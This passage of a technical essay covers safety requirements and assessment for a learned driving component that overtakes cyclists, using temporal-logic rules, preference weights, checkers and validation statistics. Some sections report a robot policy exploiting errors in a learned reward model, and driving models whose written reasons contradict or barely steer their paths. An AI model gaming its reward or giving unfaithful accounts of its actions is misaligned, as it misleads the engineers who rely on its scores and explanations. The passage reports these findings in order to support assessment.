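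- **Eventually**, $\lozenge_{[a,b]}$: it holds at one or more of those moments.
- **Until**, $\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}$: one statement holds until another becomes true, as in "the car stays behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear".

Requirement PS-12 for the cyclist component demands a gap of 1.5 metres in every overtake at 30 km/h or more. For a fast overtake that lasts two seconds, the formula is

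$$\varphi = \square_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 1.5)$$

STL also gives each path a number, its robustness, which measures how far the path is from breaking the formula. For a single threshold, robustness is the margin, here $d - 1.5$. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, because one failure is enough to break the rule. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Two invented overtakes, measured every half second, show the calculation:

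| | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overtake, gap in metres | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | |
| Margin | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | **0.1** |
| Second overtake, gap in metres | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | |
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | **−0.2** |

The first overtake meets the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. The second breaks it by 20 centimetres, even though its average gap is larger.

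Units need care when a formula mixes quantities. With the speed condition included, PS-12 becomes "the speed is below 30 km/h or the gap is at least 1.5 metres". A car that passes at 20 km/h with a gap of 0.9 metres has margins of 10 km/h and −0.6 metres, so its robustness is 10 km/h. Comparing that with a margin in metres is meaningless until someone decides how many km/h are equivalent to a metre.

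### Weights that cannot break a rule

Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres and an oncoming vehicle at least 6 seconds away. The score of a path is then

$$r = \min\big(w_1 \times \text{gap margin},\ w_2 \times \text{time margin}\big)$$

The engineers fix the formula, and people's choices determine only $w_1$ and $w_2$.

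| Path | Gap margin | Time margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 m | 1 s | 0.4 | 1 |
| Q | 0.2 m | 3 s | 0.2 | 2 |
| R | −0.1 m | 5 s | −0.1 | −1 |

Preferences can put P above Q or Q above P, but no choice of weights can put R, which breaks the rule, above either. A negative margin stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, and the smallest of several numbers is negative if any of them is. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds for every operator, so the weights never change whether a path satisfies the formula. An ordinary weighted sum could rank R first. With both weights at 1, R's margins add up to 4.9, more than P's 1.4 or Q's 3.2.

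Zero also has a fixed meaning here, unlike in a Bradley-Terry reward model, so a developer can tell the car to reject every path with a negative score.

The weights are easy to misread because, among paths that keep the rules, a smaller weight gives a rule more influence. This happens because the smallest weighted margin decides the score. Raising the gap weight from 1 to 10, for example, made the car switch to Q, the path with the smaller gap. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues warn in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that the size of a weight is hard to interpret for this kind of reason. A later paper from the same group nevertheless describes each weight as a direct measure of importance. An assessor should ask for worked examples like the table above instead of a list of weights.

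### Trials with drivers

In the first 2024 study, eight people aged 25 to 35 judged simulated driving in two scenarios. In one, the car had to stop before a stop sign, and in the other, it could stop or slow down enough to let a pedestrian cross. Karagulle and colleagues wrote a formula for each scenario, simulated 100 paths that satisfied it, and showed each participant 50 pairs. They trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. To learn the weights, they drew 1,000 random sets and kept the one that ordered the most training pairs correctly.

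| Method | Stop sign, unseen pairs | Pedestrian, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight participants, these differences are too small to show that the weighted formula predicts better. But they suggest that fixing the rules in advance did not reduce accuracy in these two scenarios.

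The researchers then tested safety with one participant's data from the stop-sign scenario. They trained the three methods on lawful driving only and gave them 100 pairs in which one path broke the rule. The weighted formula chose the lawful path every time, the Bradley-Terry model 40% of the time and the classifier 31%. When the researchers added 50 such pairs to the training data, the Bradley-Terry model reached 87% and the classifier 100%.

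The mathematics guarantees the weighted formula a perfect score. A developer could also give the Bradley-Terry model a perfect score by discarding rule-breaking paths before it ranks the rest. The useful finding is how badly the other two models did when their training data contained no violations.

Two technical details can weaken the guarantee. A rule that requires a speed of exactly zero has no positive margin, so every car that stops correctly scores 0 and the weights cannot rank them. Karagulle and colleagues replaced this condition with a yes-or-no signal. They also tried a method that adjusts the weights in small steps and replaces "smallest" and "largest" with smooth approximations. It was much slower than random sampling, and they note that softer approximations may compromise the guarantee. The software in the car should therefore use the exact smallest and largest values.

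Participants found 50 pairs tiring, so the second 2024 study chose its questions adaptively and asked at most 12. Eleven people sat in a driving simulator and compared recordings by professional racing drivers, 17 for a pedestrian crossing and 17 for overtaking on a highway. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of the answers to three further questions that each person was asked for each scenario. In those questions, people compared the top-ranked recording with the lowest-ranked, the median and a random one, which was probably easier than choosing between two similar overtakes.

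The formulas in this study also contained conditions that were not safety rules. For overtaking, Karagulle and colleagues added statements that are true of any completed safe overtake, because more statements give more weights and allow a closer fit to people's choices. For the crossing, they added comfort limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Joining comfort and safety with "and" is risky in a real car, because an emergency stop that exceeded the jerk limit would count as a violation, just like coming within 2 metres of the pedestrian. Which violation ranked as worse would depend on the learned weights. Comfort limits belong in a separate formula that the car applies only after the safety formula.

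### Finding the best weights

Random sampling may miss the best weights. An exact search is hard because weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other, for example a weight for a moment in time and a weight for the gap rule. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, remove the products by taking logarithms:

$$\log(w_a \times w_b \times \text{margin}) = \log w_a + \log w_b + \log(\text{margin})$$

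Logarithms preserve order, so the smallest margin stays the smallest and the ranking of paths doesn't change. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which existing software can solve to a proven optimum given enough time.

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the researchers first prune the formula. For example, if a car passes at 50 km/h with a gap of 1.8 metres, the rule "the speed is below 30 km/h or the gap is at least 1.5 metres" has margins of −20 and 0.3. "Or" takes the larger margin, and no positive weights can make the negative margin the larger one, so the speed branch can be dropped for this path. After pruning, every remaining margin has the same sign as the whole formula. If they are all negative, the method uses their absolute values and swaps "smallest" and "largest".

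In a robot navigation task, the researchers made up preferences for five pairs of paths, reversed one preference, and then reversed all five. Each version produced a different route that still avoided the forbidden area. This shows that the method responds to preferences, but no people took part.

The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car in front. The method learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 finishing orders and predicted the 2025 order. The percentages are the share of pairs of cars that it put in the right order.

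| Data and formula | Random weights, 2025 | Optimised, training races | Optimised, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cars that failed to start or finish | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| With those cars | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| With those cars, but no rule on lap times | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The solver stopped after four hours, so even these weights may not be the best. Optimisation improved the fit to the training races every time but improved the prediction for 2025 in only one row. When the researchers left out lap times (last row), the other weights adjusted to fit the old races more closely, and the prediction for the new race got much worse. If safety engineers omit a criterion that raters care about, a high score on the training data won't reveal the omission.

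The form of a rule also limits which preferences it can express, even where the logic is the same. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider four paths that satisfy two rules with different margins:

| Path | Margin on rule 1 | Margin on rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Four paths can be ranked in 24 ways, but with the formula "rule 1 and rule 2", the weights can produce only six of those rankings. (The paper lists seven, but it includes two impossible ones and omits a possible one.) No choice of weights can represent a rater who likes both extremes and dislikes the compromises. Writing the formula twice with "or" in between doesn't change its logical meaning, but the extra weights make all 24 rankings possible. An engineer who simplifies a redundant formula could therefore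 change how the car drives without changing what the requirement permits, and the weights would have to be learned again.

### Learning the rules from good driving

By contrast, *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns the rules as well. It starts with 83 statements that people designed or checked by hand, 63 about the traffic situation and 20 about the car's plan. A network with adjustable gates learns how to connect them with "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". It also learns thresholds, such as the highest comfortable acceleration.

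The training data are recordings of ordinary good driving, so nothing in them is labelled as wrong. A rule such as "the car is in its lane or it is not" fits every recording but is useless. The researchers counter this by gradually tightening the thresholds and favouring "and" over "or". In one type of scenario, every learned rule was trivial when they switched either measure off.

One learned rule is that the car must stay in the drivable area. Another is that it must drive comfortably unless a collision is close, which leaves room for emergency braking. A third is that the car may exceed the speed limit only while overtaking. This describes what the recorded drivers did, but a traffic authority may not accept it, and it sets no maximum speed for overtaking. Where overtaking was rare in the data, the learned rule was sometimes a plain speed limit without the exception.

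The researchers tested the rules in simulation by using them to choose among 15 proposed paths. They compared FLoRA with hand-written expert rules and a neural scorer on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

| Scenarios | Other traffic | Expert rules | Neural scorer | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Follows recordings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All | Reacts to the car | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
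| Near pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | Follows recordings | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | Reacts to the car | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Across nine types of scenario, each tested with reactive and non-reactive traffic, FLoRA beat the neural scorer in all 18 comparisons. Against the expert rules, it won 11, tied four and lost three. One of the losses was near vulnerable road users with reactive traffic, which is the more realistic setting. The scorer was also given other vehicles' movements for the next four seconds of the simulation, which a real car has to predict.

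These results are good evidence that readable rules can perform at least as well as a neural scorer, but they don't turn the learned rules into requirements. FLoRA produced 124 rules for the full set of scenarios, and none was derived from a hazard. The printed rules also keep only the strongest operator at each gate, while the trained network blends several, so an assessor would need to know how often the two agree. The rules would work better as suggestions for the engineers who write the fixed formula.

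### A checker beside the planner

A separate checker can test each path that a learned planner proposes and block those that break a written rule, so the rules and the learned preferences don't have to share a formula. Waymo uses an onboard layer this way to check paths against physical limits and traffic laws.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the well-known Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. A baseline controller is simple enough to verify but may give a slow or uncomfortable ride. A decision module switches between them depending on the situation.

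The checker has to cover every way in which a path can be dangerous. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a checker that looks only for collisions and approves a path that needs more grip than the tyres have. The checker also has to confirm, before the overtake starts, that the baseline controller could still abort it safely. If it first rejects the path when the car is already beside the cyclist, the car can no longer stay behind her.

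Perception is a harder problem, because a checker that has to find the cyclist in camera images is no longer simple. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the main controller collect evidence that its plan is safe and pass that evidence to the checker as a certificate. For an overtake, this might be the sensor readings that show an empty oncoming lane. The checker only has to verify the evidence, which takes far less code than finding it.

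Developers often want the checker to reduce the safety demands on the learned planner. ISO 26262 allows developers to lower integrity levels through decomposition, which Part 9 of *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018) covers together with the analysis of dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) describes how the developer splits a requirement into redundant ones, each of which must achieve the safety goal by itself. Sufficiently independent parts of the system must implement these requirements, or each requirement keeps the original level.

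*A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) uses an emergency braking system as an example. The designers add a lidar (a laser distance sensor) with its own detection algorithm and run the new and existing algorithms on separate processing units. Each redundant part then needs to meet ASIL A instead of the stricter ASIL B.

A checker for the cyclist component would probably fail this test at first. If it gets the cyclist's position from the same tracking computer as the planner and that position freezes, both use the wrong position, and the checker approves the path that hits her. The planner is also a problem because nobody has shown that it meets PS-12 by itself. It is more defensible to give the checker and its sensors the full integrity level and claim no safety benefit from the planner.

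Heavy fog can blind a camera and a lidar when both are working as designed, so independence from faults is also not enough. Part 9 excludes such limits of nominal performance, and Sari and Reuss propose extending the analysis of dependent failures to cover them. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes a faulty function can switch itself off and leave the vehicle in a safe state, but a driverless car in the oncoming lane has to keep driving.

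### Is extraction still necessary?

The engineers derived rule PS-12 from a hazard, and the assessor can verify the formula and the checker without knowing what the raters preferred.

Even with the safety rules written first, the car can still choose a dangerous path at the blind bend. Suppose PS-12 is the only written rule. A path with a gap of 1.5 metres has a robustness of 0, while one that swings fully into the oncoming lane and leaves 2.7 metres has a robustness of 1.2. The formula permits both, and a car that maximises robustness picks the second. The reward for extra distance comes from turning a minimum distance into a score, not from the raters' preferences. The engineers could cap the margin or add a rule about visibility, but they have to notice the problem first, and one way to notice it is to extract a description of the car's behaviour.

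Trade-offs between permitted paths also carry risk. PS-12 allows 0.2 metres for errors in estimating the cyclist's position. Suppose those errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the car plans a gap of 1.55 metres, then in about one overtake in 160 the true gap falls below 1.3 metres, which uses up the whole allowance. With a planned gap of 1.8 metres, this happens in about one overtake in 3.5 million. Both plans satisfy the rule, and the learned weights determine which one the car follows. In the simulator study, one participant's weights ranked a recording fourth out of 17 even though slight random noise could make it break the rule.

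The weights matter most when every available path breaks a rule. Karagulle and colleagues point out that weights can rearrange the rule-breaking paths among themselves, and here their effect is reversed. Suppose raters want more room for the cyclist, so the gap rule gets a weight of 1 and the oncoming-traffic rule a weight of 10. Among safe paths, the car now favours wide gaps. Then a car appears unexpectedly, and two paths remain:

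| Path | Gap margin | Time margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the cyclist at 0.5 m | −1.0 m | 0.5 s | −1 |
| Keep 1.8 m from her | 0.3 m | −0.5 s | −5 |

The car squeezes past the cyclist to avoid falling half a second short on the other rule. With equal weights, it would have kept its distance. The raters wanted to give her more room, but the weights learned from their preferences have the opposite effect in an emergency that none of them judged. Engineers should therefore specify which rules to break first, for example with a rulebook, or hand over to the baseline controller when no path complies.

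Writing the rules first makes extraction a smaller task. In a weighted formula, the learned part is a list of numbers, and an engineer can calculate its effect on any pair of paths. A neural planner is still unreadable even with a checker screening its paths, but the developer can limit the extraction to scenes where at least two paths pass the check. A decision tree grown from those scenes would use its few tests only on choices the written rules leave open.

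## How can an assessor check the document against the deployed component?

An assessor has to compare the document with the software that will drive the car, because a document can match the raters' choices and the reward model's scores and still be wrong about how the car drives.

Suppose the document for the cyclist component contains the sentence "The car does not start an overtake while a detected oncoming vehicle is less than 6 seconds away." There are three ways to check it:

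| Compare the document with | Test | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The raters | Apply the sentence to pairs of clips that the extraction did not use, and count how often it picks the clip that people chose | The sentence leaves out something the raters cared about |
| The reward model | Have the reward model score overtakes with an oncoming vehicle 5 and 7 seconds away | The extraction was inaccurate |
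| The policy | Let the release version of the software drive through new simulated scenes, and measure the time to the oncoming vehicle whenever the car pulls out | Training or deployment changed the behaviour |

Comparing the sentence with the raters and the reward model helps to locate a fault. If the sentence fits the raters but not the reward model, the reward model has probably learned a different criterion. If it fits both but not the car, the engineers should look at how they trained the policy. A figure such as "96% agreement" is of little use until the developer specifies which comparison produced it.

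### Why the car can depart from its reward model

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the policy's starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example with $\beta = 1$ shows what this can do:

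| Outcome | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe overtake | 2.5 | 20% | 46% |
| Wide overtake just before a blind bend | 2.4 | 10% | 21% |
| Hesitating and never overtaking | 0.9 | 70% | 33% |

The reward model ranks the safe overtake above the dangerous one, so a document that reported this ranking would be correct. But training still doubles the number of dangerous overtakes, because a dangerous overtake scores far higher than the hesitation it replaces.

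*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a robot arm that had to open the middle one of several drawers. A learned reward model called Robometer scored images of the attempts. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the simulator's record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials after training on Robometer and in 10.0% after training on task completion.

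Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. It had looked reliable by the usual measure, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because the robot had achieved very little in most of the failures, which made them easy to recognise.

A developer can look for this problem before training, because the calculation needs only the starting policy's behaviour and its scores. Luo and colleagues did this for a stacking task with three object arrangements and predicted which one would show the problem. After training, the robot stacked the wrong object 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and the problem did not grow in the other two. For the cyclist component, the developer could sort the starting policy's drives by the hazards in the hazard analysis. Any dangerous outcome that scores better than the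 outcomes it could replace is likely to become more frequent.

Prolonged training against the same reward model can also reverse the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that as a policy moves away from its starting point, its true reward first rises and then stalls or falls, because the policy increasingly exploits errors in the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from this finding.

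Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training gains nothing from the data and risks exploiting errors. More data helps only slowly. The researchers tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by just 40%. Their formula fitted the best achievable gains closely, although the experiments used chatbot answers and a large reward model in place of human raters.

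Choosing the best of $N$ candidates is also a form of optimisation, with $K = \ln N - (N-1)/N$. The cyclist component does this whenever it picks a path. If an update lets the path generator propose 64 independent paths instead of 12, $K$ doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 without any change to the reward model. The larger set is more likely to include a path whose score is too high, so the car might drive differently even though a document about the reward model would be as accurate as before.

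The training set-up can also make a car drive differently from what the reward favours. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tuned a driving planner with a reward that scored each planned path by itself, then tested it in closed loop, where the car follows its plan for a moment and plans again from wherever it ends up. The planner succeeded in 78.1% of 180 events, chosen for the way the originally released model failed in them. The released model did better, at 82.2%, because the tuned planner's paths contained an offset that the car repeated every time it planned again. When the car's position was updated during training, the success rate reached 95.2%.

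The starting point also mattered. The reward that had led to 78.1% led to only 62.6% when the planner was not first trained to imitate the target driving. A document that described only the reward would be identical for both planners.

### What a thousand scenes can prove

Count a disagreement whenever the car does something that the document rules out. If this happens in a share $p$ of scenes and the scenes are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ scenes is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 scenes, that chance falls to 5% when

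$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.003$$

A developer who finds no disagreements in 1,000 scenes can claim, with 95% confidence, that the true disagreement rate is at most about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenes.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that SOTIF contains the same calculation for test driving. The required distance without a dangerous event is $-\ln(\alpha)/A$, where $A$ is the acceptable rate of dangerous events and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of passing a system that isn't good enough. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the required distance is about $3/A$.

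A developer can plan for a few disagreements by testing more scenes. Showing that the disagreement rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenes if the plan allows no disagreements, 4,700 if it allows one and 6,300 if it allows two. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding scenes after a failed test until the result looks acceptable raises the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

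The scenes must also be independent. If the developer produces 1,000 scenes by slightly varying the speeds in 20 recordings, those scenes may provide little more evidence than the original 20.

The 0.3% also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure for scenes drawn as often as they occur in real operation. Testers often pick scenes because they are difficult, which can be a good way to find faults, but the share of failures among such scenes is not the failure rate on the road. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Correcting many such faults may improve safety less than correcting one fault that causes frequent failures.

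### Rare and severe hazards

A random sample contains few rare scenes. If one encounter with a cyclist in 1,000 takes place before a blind bend, a random sample of 10,000 encounters includes about ten such cases. If the document and the component agree throughout the sample, the overall disagreement rate is at most 0.03%, but the rate before blind bends could still be as high as 26%.

Suppose society would accept one fatal head-on collision in 100 million encounters with cyclists. Showing directly that a system meets this limit would take about 300 million simulated encounters without such a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe two ways SOTIF reduces this effort.

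One is to count the dangerous behaviour instead of the harm. Suppose an oncoming vehicle appears in 10% of the cases where the car pulls out before a blind bend, nobody can avoid the collision in 25% of those, and 80% of the collisions are fatal. Pulling out is then fatal 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.25 × 0.8), so the car may do it once in 2 million encounters. The other is to test only the scenes that trigger the behaviour:

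| What the test counts | Acceptable rate | Scenes needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal head-on collisions, in all encounters | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Pulling out before a blind bend, in all encounters | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |
| Pulling out, in encounters before a blind bend | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |

A developer can simulate 6,000 blind bends, but every factor in the calculation then needs evidence. Some factors depend on the car itself, since a car that completes an overtake quickly meets fewer oncoming vehicles. Uncertainties also add up. If the developer estimates the frequency of blind bends from a sample, that estimate and the simulation result each need 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, which raises the number of simulated scenes from 6,000 to about 7,400. The simulator must also reproduce what the cameras would record behind a hedge, and Zhao and colleagues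 note that no rigorous methods exist for translating a simulator's realism into measurable risk. Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

An overall rate also gives every disagreement the same importance. The next invented example multiplies each disagreement by the harm it might cause:

| Scene | Share of encounters | Disagreement rate | Harm per disagreement | Share of disagreements | Share of harm |
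|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 99% | 2% | 1 | 99% | 15% |
| Oncoming vehicle in view | 0.9% | 1% | 100 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Blind bend | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 78% |

More than three quarters of the harm comes from the blind bends, but a developer who wanted to reduce the overall disagreement rate would work on the clear roads, where the car perhaps passes a little faster than the document allows. People will argue about whether a head-on collision counts 1,000 times as much as an uncomfortable pass, so a separate limit for each hazard is easier to defend than a weighted average. An average can also hide a single serious error, like the one about the pedestrian in the Reasonable Crowd study.

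### Changing one feature at a time

A document may match the car's behaviour but give the wrong reason for it, such as a wide gap when the real reason is a low speed. An assessor can check the reason with a counterfactual test, by changing one feature, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the score or the driving changes as it should if the document is right.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated such tests for reward models that score chatbot answers. Their system works in four steps:

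1. A language model, the explainer, sees two answers and which one the reward model scored higher. It proposes reasons, such as "presents the answer in a more organised format".
2. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, with as few other changes as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
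4. The explainer trains on the results with DPO, so that it proposes more reasons of the kind that pass.

The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. The table shows how many reasons passed in both directions. It compares the best version of RewardExplainer for each reward model with GPT-4o and with an older method that picks reasons from a fixed list.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
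|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Training on the test results helps, but more than half of the proposed reasons still failed, even though they looked plausible. When FsfairX was the reward model, a language model that saw only a proposed reason and the two answers could tell which answer FsfairX had scored higher 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% of the same explainer's reasons passed both edits. An assessor who reads an extracted document and finds that every sentence fits the examples has done something like the first, easier test.

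An edit can also change more than the property it is meant to test. One proposed reason for a higher score was that an answer "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The question was why cattle can fly, and the edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer, a confused paragraph that mentioned wings. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit also made the answer clearer and more correct, so the rise may have little to do with sentence order. Any change in the expected direction counts as a pass, however small, so an assessor should also set a minimum size.

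He and colleagues also used the method to look for faults in the reward models. They selected pairs where the reward model and people disagreed, and kept the reasons that passed both edits. For RM-Mistral, this led to six suspicious patterns in its scoring, including rewarding padding and polished language. Retraining on examples that targeted these patterns raised the model's score on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so much of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the targeting. The search would still be useful for driving, because it finds criteria that the reward model uses and the raters don't share.

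Paths should be easier to edit than text, because an engineer can change a gap by exactly 0.2 metres. However, it is hard to change only the gap. If the engineer moves the car's path away from the cyclist, the car also moves further into the oncoming lane, which may itself change the score. It is better to leave the path alone and move the cyclist towards the kerb. According to the five-leaf tree for the cyclist component, increasing the gap from 1.6 to 1.8 metres on a clear road should raise the score from 2.0 to 2.5. Adding a hedge that hides the road ahead should not affect the score.

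The assessor should repeat each edit in different scenes, because a feature may matter only in combination with another. The assessor should also check which path the car chooses, because a path's score can change without changing that choice.

### Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

Some driving models write a reason before they choose a path, such as "nudge left to pass the stopped truck". It would be convenient if the developer could file these sentences as documentation.

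Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They checked whether the path went to the side that the text named. They also changed the text, for example from "left" to "right", and compared how far the path moved with how far it moved after a harmless rewording. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

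The model AutoVLA's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. But when the researchers rewrote the stated decision, the path moved by only 0.20 metres on average, about 8% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres. The text usually describes the path correctly, but its content hardly affects the path.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.64 metres, 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the decision's content had some influence. But the path went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure may exaggerate the problem because it uses the end of the path. A car that nudges left around a truck can still end up further right if the road curves that way.

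The researchers also edited the camera images to remove the object named as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but the model's path did not always match that explanation.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the driving models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that contradicted their actions. Training with a critic that checked for such contradictions produced the most consistent model overall but made its paths about 5% less accurate. Developers can therefore improve a model's written reasons, but those reasons need the same tests as an extracted document before they can serve as evidence.

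### When a language model drafts or applies the requirements

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a clause on confidence in software tools, such as compilers and test programs. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, engineers rate each tool on impact and error detection. Impact is TI1 if an error in the tool could not affect safety and TI2 if it could. Error detection is TD1 if the engineers are highly confident that they would prevent or catch such an error, TD2 if their confidence is medium and TD3 otherwise.

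The two ratings determine the tool confidence level. A rating of TI1 or TD1 gives level 1, which requires no qualification. A tool rated TI2 is at level 2 if it is also rated TD2, and at level 3 if it is rated TD3. The developer must qualify tools at levels 2 and 3. According to the chipmaker Renesas, the qualification methods depend on the level.

A language model that drafts requirements is TI2, because a mistake in a requirement can end up in the car. Its detection rating depends on how engineers use the draft. Suppose the model writes a minimum gap of 1.0 metre in PS-12 instead of 1.5. Engineers who derive the distance from the hazard themselves will notice the error, which supports TD1. But if the model leaves out the requirement about blind bends, nothing in the draft will alert engineers who only review it. To claim TD1 for omissions, the developer needs a hazard analysis that doesn't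 start from the model's draft.

The developer can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch all of 100 planted errors, they miss at most about 3% of errors of that kind, with 95% confidence. The engineering consultancy LHP advises companies to determine the confidence level for each use of AI instead of assuming level 1, and warns that AI-generated documents are not safety-case evidence by default. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) sets similar rules for a language model used in hazard analysis. The model must give its confidence and evidence for each hazard, flag every standard it cites as needing a check, and never present its output as ready for certification.

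A second language model can review the first model's draft. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes such a reviewer at Nvidia, which checks software requirements and is classified as a tool under ISO 26262. This helps only if the reviewer catches the drafting model's errors, and two similar models may overlook the same hazard.

Updates are another difficulty. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that language models change quickly, but each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. The developer should therefore keep the same model version and prompts throughout the project. The draft standard ISO 22440 may offer more specific guidance, as it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project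 on Linux in safety applications.

If a language model applies the requirements to test results, it is again classed as TI2, because an error can turn a failure into a pass. The models that Clifford and colleagues tested often changed their votes when they judged the same case twice, which makes TD1 hard to justify without a second check on every verdict. For PS-12, a short program that measures the gap is much easier to qualify. If the language model applies the principles inside the car, it is part of the vehicle's software and has to meet the safety requirements itself, and the clause on tools no longer covers it.

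### Monitoring and retraining

Betschinske and colleagues explain that SOTIF requires developers to keep monitoring a system after release, including whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. An extracted document can help, because software in the car can compare each overtake with it and record every mismatch. This software doesn't intervene, so a false alarm does little harm. The developer can therefore also check the car against descriptive sentences that would be unsuitable as limits, such as "the car usually waits when the gap would be under 1.2 metres".

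If the developer's tests showed a disagreement rate of at most 0.3% and the fleet overtakes 50,000 cyclists a month, about 150 mismatches in a month would be consistent with the tests. A count of 400 would suggest that the test scenes don't resemble the roads where the cars drive. The monitor uses the car's own estimate of the cyclist's position, so it can't detect errors in that estimate.

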